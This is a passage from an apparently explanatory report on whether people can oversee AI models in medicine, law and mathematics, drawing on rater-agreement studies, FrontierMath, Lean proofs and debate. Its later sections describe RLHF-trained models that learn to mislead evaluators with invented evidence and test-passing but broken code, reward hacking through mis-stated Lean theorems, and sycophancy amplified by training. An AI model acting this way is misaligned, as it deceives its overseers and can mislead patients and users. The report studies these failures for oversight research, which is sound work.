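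The two comparisons used cases from different places, one set included images, and different people wrote the rubrics. Any of these differences could explain why physicians with time won one comparison and lost the other. Neither result settles the matter for medicine as a whole. The comparison within *MedRealMM* is more reliable because it used the same cases and rubrics for both groups. Physicians who took their time wrote better replies than doctors working on a consultation platform, so a model that outperforms the platform doctors doesn't necessarily outperform physicians with more time.

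### How often physicians agree about an answer

All these scores rest on physicians' opinions of what makes a good answer. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on HealthBench replies. For each judgement, a physician decided whether a reply met one criterion, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

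Agreement of about 78% is only about 13 percentage points above chance. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's own evaluation found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and models.

More than four-fifths of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case, while differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The data don't support the idea that a few careless or unusually strict graders caused the disagreement.

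Whether specialists agree more within their own field is relevant to the choice of reference point. Borgohain and Mariathas found no such effect, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect.

They did find one cause that a developer could do something about. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times higher when the conversation lacked information or used ambiguous wording. Real medical uncertainty, where even complete information would leave the answer open, made no difference. (Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would not bring the physicians into line.)

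Physicians agreed most on replies that were clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly arithmetic, since physicians who all pass a reply cannot disagree about it, but Borgohain and Mariathas still found a weaker pattern after allowing for that. This matters for training because a strong model rarely writes a clearly bad reply, so raters usually have to choose between two decent ones, where physicians' choices are least dependable.

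In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics for particular patient visits, and each rubric was used to rank ten AI-written notes about the same visit. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the later experiments, two clinicians' rankings had a median tau of 0.38 to 0.43, which means they agreed on the order of about 70% of pairs, leaving ties aside. Rubrics written by a language model agreed with the clinicians slightly better, at 0.42 to 0.46. By then, the notes were good enough that any two graders would have found it hard to tell them apart in quality.

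Matching this level of agreement does not make an AI judge reliable. If two physicians agree 70% of the time, at least one of them is wrong in the other 30%, and a model that agrees with each of them also 70% of the time may be making mistakes of its own.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared AI judges with physicians on five sets of clinical cases and found that no model matched physicians on all five. The sets included teaching and emergency cases like those that Brodeur and colleagues had used. Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time on the teaching cases and 91% on the emergency cases, while physicians agreed with one another 77% and 88% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, however, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, and GPT-5's average score was 15 points lower than the physicians'. The AI judges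 also disagreed with one another, even when they scored the same reply with the same rubric.

### What people do with wrong advice

An overseer has to catch wrong answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that doctors had answered on the online platform HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as accurate and 44% as inaccurate. They then showed a mixture of the doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers to 300 people recruited online, in three experiments of about 100 people each.

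In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, they judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice.

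The measures of oversight from the MMLU discussion also apply to these figures. The participants approved 95% of the right answers and caught 13% of the wrong ones. If they had judged the model's answers in their original mix, 56% right and 44% wrong, their verdicts would have been correct 59% of the time (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.13), compared with 56% for someone who approved every answer unread. The Matthews correlation of their verdicts is only about 0.14.

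That is a very weak training signal, though it carries a little information. It may also be slightly unfair to the participants, because the physicians had only been unsure about some of the "inaccurate" answers.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but laypeople have not necessarily become better at noticing the mistakes that remain. These are probably harder to notice, because models that write better also make wrong answers sound more convincing.

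Physicians had a different weakness in the same study. Six who did not know the source of each answer rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally, but three who did know gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. In training, raters normally know that a model wrote what they are reading. If they were harsher on all AI answers, it would not matter much when they chose between two of them, but it could when they approved or rejected answers one at a time.

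A randomised trial tested doctors' resistance to bad advice more directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them got recommendations without errors, while the other half got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors. According to NEJM Clinician, there were six cases, all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of them consulted the model.

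| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The physicians with flawed advice still got most of their first-choice diagnoses right, so they were not simply copying. Because both groups got advice, the difference between them combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and the trial doesn't show how the same doctors would have done without any. The trial also used planted errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own errors.

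The trial shows that a doctor who can diagnose a case may do it worse after reading a confident wrong answer. This undermines the assumption that anyone who can do a task can also judge a model's attempt at it. The physicians were not grading the model's output for a reward, so the trial is indirect evidence of how they would act as raters. It also tests consultancy, in a loose sense.

### Legal work

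GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, includes lawyers among its 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience built the tasks from their own work. Their former employers include large law firms such as White & Case and Kirkland & Ellis. Each task has a request, a professional's finished work and often reference files. Other experts in the same occupation compare the professional's work with a model's version without being told which is which.

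Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model across all occupations in the 2025 paper. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%. A current model would very likely score higher, because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each have several successors and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the test.

The evidence about lawyers is thin. The 220 tasks that experts graded include only five for each occupation. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives 45 verdicts per model on five pieces of legal work. A high or low win rate for lawyers could easily depend on which five tasks were chosen. It would also compare the model's work with that of an experienced practitioner, not the best specialist in that area of law.

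GDPval is more informative about judging, because it records how long the graders took. On the graded tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. Reviewing took about a quarter of the time, which supports the view that checking is easier than doing. But 109 minutes is far longer than a crowdworker normally spends on a pair of answers, and a developer who wants a hundred thousand verdicts would have to pay for that time on each one.

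Even with that much time, pairs of graders agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. Suppose that each comparison has one right verdict and that graders err independently. Two equally good graders who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time. (Some comparisons surely have no right verdict, because graders also considered style and layout, so 82% is only a rough guide.)

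Patwardhan and colleagues also had new experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, the new experts preferred the model's version. They most often rated the model's work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including around 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors such as recommending fraud. The experts therefore found serious errors in the model's work, but the study had no independent answer key, so it can't show how many they missed.

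The tasks were also better specified than legal practice. Each came with its full context, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions and left it to work out what mattered. Models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the work got longer. Results on a two-hour memo are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would write the report on 2,000 contracts, or how well a lawyer could check it before approving it.

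An exam for future judges sets a higher standard than a comparison with ordinary practitioners. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. Candidates must know the legislation and apply it to a case. The models did fairly well in preliminary experiments, but when they took the actual exam under the same rules as the human candidates, and the real committee marked their answers, none passed.

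This evidence comes from one national exam in Polish, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. It still shows how a good score on a practice test can mislead, and the experts had no apparent trouble finding the models' work inadequate.

Some legal questions don't have experts in the usual sense. Courts often ask whether somebody behaved reasonably, and juries of ordinary people may have to answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, study whether chatbots answer such questions the way people do. They mention the prospect of "silicon jurors" and note that many scholars think judgements of reasonableness vary between demographic groups. If the standard is what ordinary people find reasonable, a model can predict their view better or worse than a lawyer can, but it is hard to say what superhuman judgement of reasonableness would mean. A panel of senior judges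 would not necessarily oversee a model better on these questions than twelve members of the public.

Laypeople need an expert for most legal advice, but they may not choose one. Schneiders and colleagues, in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), gave members of the public advice from lawyers and from a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, though far from perfectly.

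The researchers did not match the advice for length or complexity of language, so participants may have preferred the way the model wrote. If they were raters, training would reward that style whether or not the advice was legally correct. The experiments also measured willingness to act on advice rather than judgments of its accuracy, so they can't show how many legal errors laypeople catch.

### What the evidence supports for each reference point

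None of these studies tested crowdworkers as such, so laypeople stand in for them here. The online participants in Shekar and colleagues' study are probably the closest match, though crowdworkers with written guidelines, practice and a search engine might do better. In these studies, models were far better than laypeople at identifying medical conditions from a written scenario, and laypeople could barely distinguish accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones, so both the performance gap and the oversight gap look large. In law, the studies measured only which advice laypeople preferred and whether they recognised its source.

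Even models from 2024 have outperformed ordinary practitioners in most comparisons of diagnosis from written records. Models have also done better on OpenAI's tests of written medical advice. Those results don't extend to examining a patient or drawing out a history, and in the 2025 GDPval results, professionals did slightly better than the best model across occupations. Practitioners are much more useful as judges than laypeople, but they often disagree with each other about a decent answer, and wrong advice from a model makes their reasoning worse.

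For specialists with time and tools, the results conflict. Physicians with unlimited time lost to a model on HealthBench Professional, but unhurried physicians won on *MedRealMM*, and one chief physician stayed ahead in prenatal reasoning. In law, the closest thing to a test at this level is the Polish exam, which the models failed. None of these studies measured the oversight gap for specialists by giving a panel of them a model's answers and checking their verdicts against a more reliable standard.

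A model's higher benchmark score doesn't show whether physicians would spot the faults in its replies. On HealthBench Professional, physicians scored 43.7 out of 100 for replies they wrote themselves, while the winning product scored 59.0. Physicians also wrote the scoring criteria, and they knew a good deal about what the product's replies lacked, even though it had beaten their colleagues at writing them.

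## Mathematics: models against the best experts

Specialists with enough time still outperform models in some medical comparisons. In mathematics, models now solve almost every problem in one of the hardest tests experts have written. They have also solved some problems that no mathematician had solved.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, launched in July 2025, originally had 50 exceptionally difficult problems, 48 of them private. Each problem has one definite answer, often a whole number, so a computer can mark solutions.

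| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | About 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

The score for o4-mini is from Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the score for Claude Fable 5 is from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported Astra's score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). It also reported that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best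 models.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but this access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The model solved 55% of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and only 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had.

### The human baseline

Epoch AI's figures for people come from easier questions. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT with about forty subject experts and exceptional undergraduates. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI.

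The average team solved 19% of the questions, and o4-mini solved 22%. The eight teams combined solved 35%, including every question that the model solved. Whether the model beat humans therefore depends on whether it is compared with the average team or with all eight combined, and neither comparison is quite fair. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects, which lowers the average. The combined score counts a question as solved if any team solved it, so people had up to eight attempts at each question, while the model had one.

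Time probably hurt the people more. A team of five had slightly less than one person-hour for each question, although 70% of the questions were at research level. Epoch AI thinks people would have done substantially better with longer. It put the human baseline for the whole of FrontierMath at somewhere between 30% and 50%, after a rough adjustment for difficulty that it didn't fully trust. (The same adjustment would have given o4-mini about 37% on the full test, where it actually scored 19%.)

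All 23 questions came from Tiers 1 to 3, so the competition gives no human score for Tier 4. The closest substitute is the answer key. A specialist wrote each problem and took as much time as necessary to work out the answer, so a model that scores 97.6% has nearly matched all of these specialists, each in their own field. No single mathematician could be expected to do that, because nobody knows the frontier of every field the problems cover.

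FrontierMath marks only the final answer, however, whereas research mathematics requires a proof.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

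Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports first results in which GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture on all six attempts, once for only $47, but all 172 attempts at problems outside those five failed.

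Within weeks, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

Current models failed on the other 51 problems, but this doesn't show that experts are better, since experts haven't solved them either. The set also excluded any problem that people had already solved, so a model that solved some of the 17 might still do worse than a specialist on an ordinary research question. A fair test would give models and experts the same new problems and the same few months.

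Even so, these results challenge the strongest human reference point, the best experts, more than anything in medicine or law does. When a model proves a conjecture that specialists knew about but had not settled, we can no longer rely on experts' ability to do the task as a guarantee that they can check the model's attempt.

### Errors in the experts' answer key

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals among the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

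On that page, Epoch AI doesn't identify who or what found the errors. Digital Applied attributes the discovery to an audit by Epoch AI and describes the errors as small but critical. It is unclear whether mathematicians found them unaided or whether models' answers led them to look again. If they did, the models were already helping to correct the standard Epoch AI used to measure them.

According to Digital Applied, scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. That would happen if some right answers were marked wrong under the old key. In the worst case, where the old key was wrong on all 19 affected Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would have scored 62%. Part of the rise from 38% to 88% in the table may therefore come from the corrected key rather than from better models.

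The mathematicians who wrote these problems had nearly the best conditions an expert can have. They chose the questions, took as long as they liked, and had other mathematicians check the results. The errors don't mean that they were bad at mathematics, because one careless condition in the wording can spoil a question. But an answer key with errors in two out of five problems can't serve as the ceiling for a model that gets nearly everything right, and someone had to recheck the whole set before the best models' scores meant much.

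A FrontierMath answer is also unusually easy to check, since it's often a single number. A research proof may run to hundreds of pages, and a mistake on any page can invalidate the whole argument.

### Refereeing 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. A group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours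 to translate it into Lean and verify it.

People have taken much longer to understand the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it was "not written for humans." The mathematicians' confidence came largely from Lean, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains.

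On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

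Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The rest depend on readers to check them, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

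Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof. He warned that acceptance would take time.

Part of the difficulty is the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got the answer that at least one high-profile result was a "serious hallucination". That answer might be right or wrong, and an AI judge's opinion is little use as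 a reward until somebody can tell which.

Experts need days to check even a small batch of informal proofs, as Scientific American reported in early 2026 about First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems. Experts soon questioned solutions that had looked credible at first. Major results usually take months or years to check. If one specialist needed only a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would occupy about 15 people with the right expertise for a year. This resembles the lawyer's problem with the 2,000 contracts, except that some of these reviewers also couldn't have produced the work themselves.

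### What a proof checker settles

Lean removes most of this work. The model writes the statement and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. A crowdworker could run the check on a laptop and get the same result as the world's leading specialist, without understanding the proof.

When a proof passes Lean's check, the oversight gap on correctness is close to zero, however far ahead of people the model is. Epoch AI notes that Lean surely has some bugs, but expects wrong acceptances to be extremely rare. To guard against cheating, the Erdős test also uses a program called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the conjecture and rejects any submission that proves a different statement or adds unapproved assumptions.

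The trusted copy must still match what mathematicians meant. An old theorem says that for every whole number n ≥ 1, there is a prime greater than n and at most 2n. If someone writes it in Lean but leaves out the condition n ≥ 1, the statement also covers n = 0, where it is false because no prime is both greater than 0 and at most 0. A model could submit a one-line disproof, and Lean would correctly accept it. If training rewarded every accepted proof or disproof, the model would learn to look for such slips, which is reward hacking even though the checker makes no mistakes.

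Someone has to catch this by reading, though reading a statement is much less work than reading a proof. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the 68 statements in the Erdős set. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those to confirm that it matched the original problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), discussing an earlier OpenAI release, says that its writer had no standing to judge the results but could discuss how they were guaranteed. Checking a statement takes more expertise than discussing the guarantee, because the reader must understand the original problem.

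Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem probably holds, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument in the 166-page paper, which is the one people are trying to learn from.

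A dispute over another Millennium Problem concerned how the problem was stated. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Five physicists examined the claim and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary mathematical language.

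Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quoted a passage on page 12 of the official problem description that rules out "weak-existence" as a solution to the existence part unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. In his view, OpenAI had proved exactly this weak kind of existence. Both sides can accept that the code compiles, so running Lean again can't resolve their disagreement about whether it proves what the prize asks for.

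Formal proof can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the informal proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI, the paper could cite a deep earlier theorem, but the Lean version had to build it from first principles because the standard library didn't include it. AI translation is reducing this work, and by November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was describing it as a change to mathematics itself. As the library grows, fewer proofs should need this much extra work.

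### Where debate would have work to do

Debate adds nothing to the verdict on a proof that Lean has accepted, provided people trust the formal statement. A developer can reward the model with the checker's result, as in the training on verifiable rewards described earlier. The same is true of problems with a reliable final answer, including the competition-style problems that Kenton and colleagues used in their 2026 debate-training experiments. Models can be far better than any mathematician on these tasks without creating a need for debate.

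Debate is much more useful for informal proofs. A debater attacking one of the withdrawn manuscripts in the October release could have pointed to the line with the wrong sign. A judge might then have needed to redo only one calculation instead of understanding the whole argument. The debaters could even write the disputed step in Lean and check it automatically, which would usually take less work than formalising the whole proof. This would add a machine check of the final step to the proof example in the 2018 debate paper.

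Debate might not work on the hardest manuscripts. An honest opponent may suspect that a thousand-page proof is wrong without being able to find the mistake, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Requiring a Lean proof makes the player who claims to have a proof responsible for showing that it is correct. Where formalisation is practical, it therefore looks like a better safeguard than debate for correctness alone.

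The choice of statement suits debate better. Formal statements are often short, and a missing condition can be easy to see once someone points it out. One player could defend a translation while the other searched for a case it handles wrongly, such as n = 0. Woit made a similar move in the Yang–Mills dispute when he cited page 12. Most readers can confirm that the passage is there, but a judge would still need to know the field to decide whether OpenAI's result falls under it.

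Significance is harder to judge. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, drawing on a *New Scientist* report of 4 December, describes the opposite case, in which a result's importance was initially missed. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs contained a result about the minimum size of circuits needed for a computation, which was more important than the result the model was meant to prove.

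A debater could produce the earlier paper or point out the overlooked consequence, and a judge could check either. But how much a result matters is partly a question of taste, and Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to rank open problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). That ranking has no answer key, so nobody could confirm that the debate had led the judge to the right verdict.

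## The argument that the overseer actually used sets the gap

Mathematicians, doctors and lawyers can catch many of a model's mistakes, but their verdicts shape the model only if a developer turns them into reward. One case for using debate now starts from this fact:

1. Training rewards what the overseer approves, not what the best available expert would approve.
2. On many tasks, the overseer cannot tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing.
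3. Optimisation, the repeated adjustment of the model towards higher reward, finds such errors and widens them.
4. The oversight gap therefore opens when models pass that overseer, whatever experts could do.
5. Debate narrows the gap.

If the first three premises hold, premise 4 follows, and it contradicts the claim that debate can wait until models surpass the best experts. Premise 5 is empirical and depends on how judges perform when they read a debate.

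### Whose approval becomes the reward

Premise 1 mostly describes how RLHF works. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct program. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. The human reward is the verdict of individual people with limited time. The third is a cheap automatic stand-in for such verdicts, usually a reward model, which inherits the raters' weaknesses.

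The best available expert could supply something close to the oracle reward. The model never sees it unless somebody pays for it.

### Errors that lean one way

Raters can make many errors without doing much harm. Suppose they always recognise the right answer but press the wrong button 40% of the time. The right answer still wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model weakly favours it, scoring it about 0.4 higher than the wrong one.

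The argument therefore depends on errors being biased in one direction, as they are when raters favour whatever sounds convincing. The laypeople who accepted 87% of inaccurate medical answers are one example. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a different kind of bias in two sets of training ratings, where some annotators were inconsistent in a systematic way that favoured one direction. Removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The reward can therefore depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, although this doesn't show that raters missed errors, because judgements of harm often have no answer key.

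In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how training responds to a bias in raters' preferences. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Suppose a patient writes that ibuprofen is surely fine with warfarin, and in 73% of comparisons raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the patient. The reward model then scores agreement 1 point above correction. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

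| Training pressure β | Raters favour agreement, model agrees 20% of the time at first | Raters favour correction, model agrees 20% at first | Raters favour agreement, model agrees 1% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% | 17% |

In the first case, raters with a moderate preference for agreement produce a model that almost always agrees. In the second, the same pressure nearly eliminates the fault, so optimisation isn't harmful in itself. In the last column, a model that rarely makes the mistake before training changes much less, because training has few bad answers to reinforce.

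Shapira and colleagues also found that light training can reduce sycophancy while heavy training increases it. This can happen when corrections get higher rewards on average but a few rare sycophantic answers get extremely high ones, because e^(βr) gives the extremes more weight as training gets heavier. A developer who tests the model early could therefore be reassured too soon. In their experiments, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed. They found such gaps often, though only for some prompts.

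Optimisation therefore increases an overseer's errors, as in premise 3, only when wrong answers of some recognisable kind receive more reward than right ones and the model produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

Wen and colleagues tried to observe this process with real people. They trained models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time, on two tasks. In the first, adapted from QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset.

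The reading task used 35 evaluators recruited on the freelance site Upwork. All were native English speakers with experience of such questions, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups practised first and earned more for correct verdicts.

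These evaluators did not provide the reward during training. The reading model's reward came from either a reward model built for the task or a general one fitted to users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

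| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first column, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance on a two-option question. They had not put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers took slightly longer over the later programs. The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

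When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This supports premise 1, because changing the reward changed the result while the evaluators' abilities stayed the same.

Later work has seriously weakened the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. When neither the model nor its judge can find out the answer, training can improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

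The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and let that model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

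The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they pointed out that common training software often shortens its inputs. The first point is reasonable for a rater who can't check the text, but their own evaluators had the passage and could at least look up a quotation in it. The researchers also gave no good reason to hide the story from the model that had to answer the question.

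The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In programming, shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. The programming result therefore still counts as evidence for premise 3, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The reading result is now better evidence for the opposite conclusion, that a model may become more accurate under an imperfect reward when it can earn that reward by being right.

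Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability, so nobody knows whether professional programmers with an afternoon for each program would have been misled by the same model.

### When users' approval was part of the reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval can teach a model to mislead them. They say this has happened in commercial systems, and that the cause was training on feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

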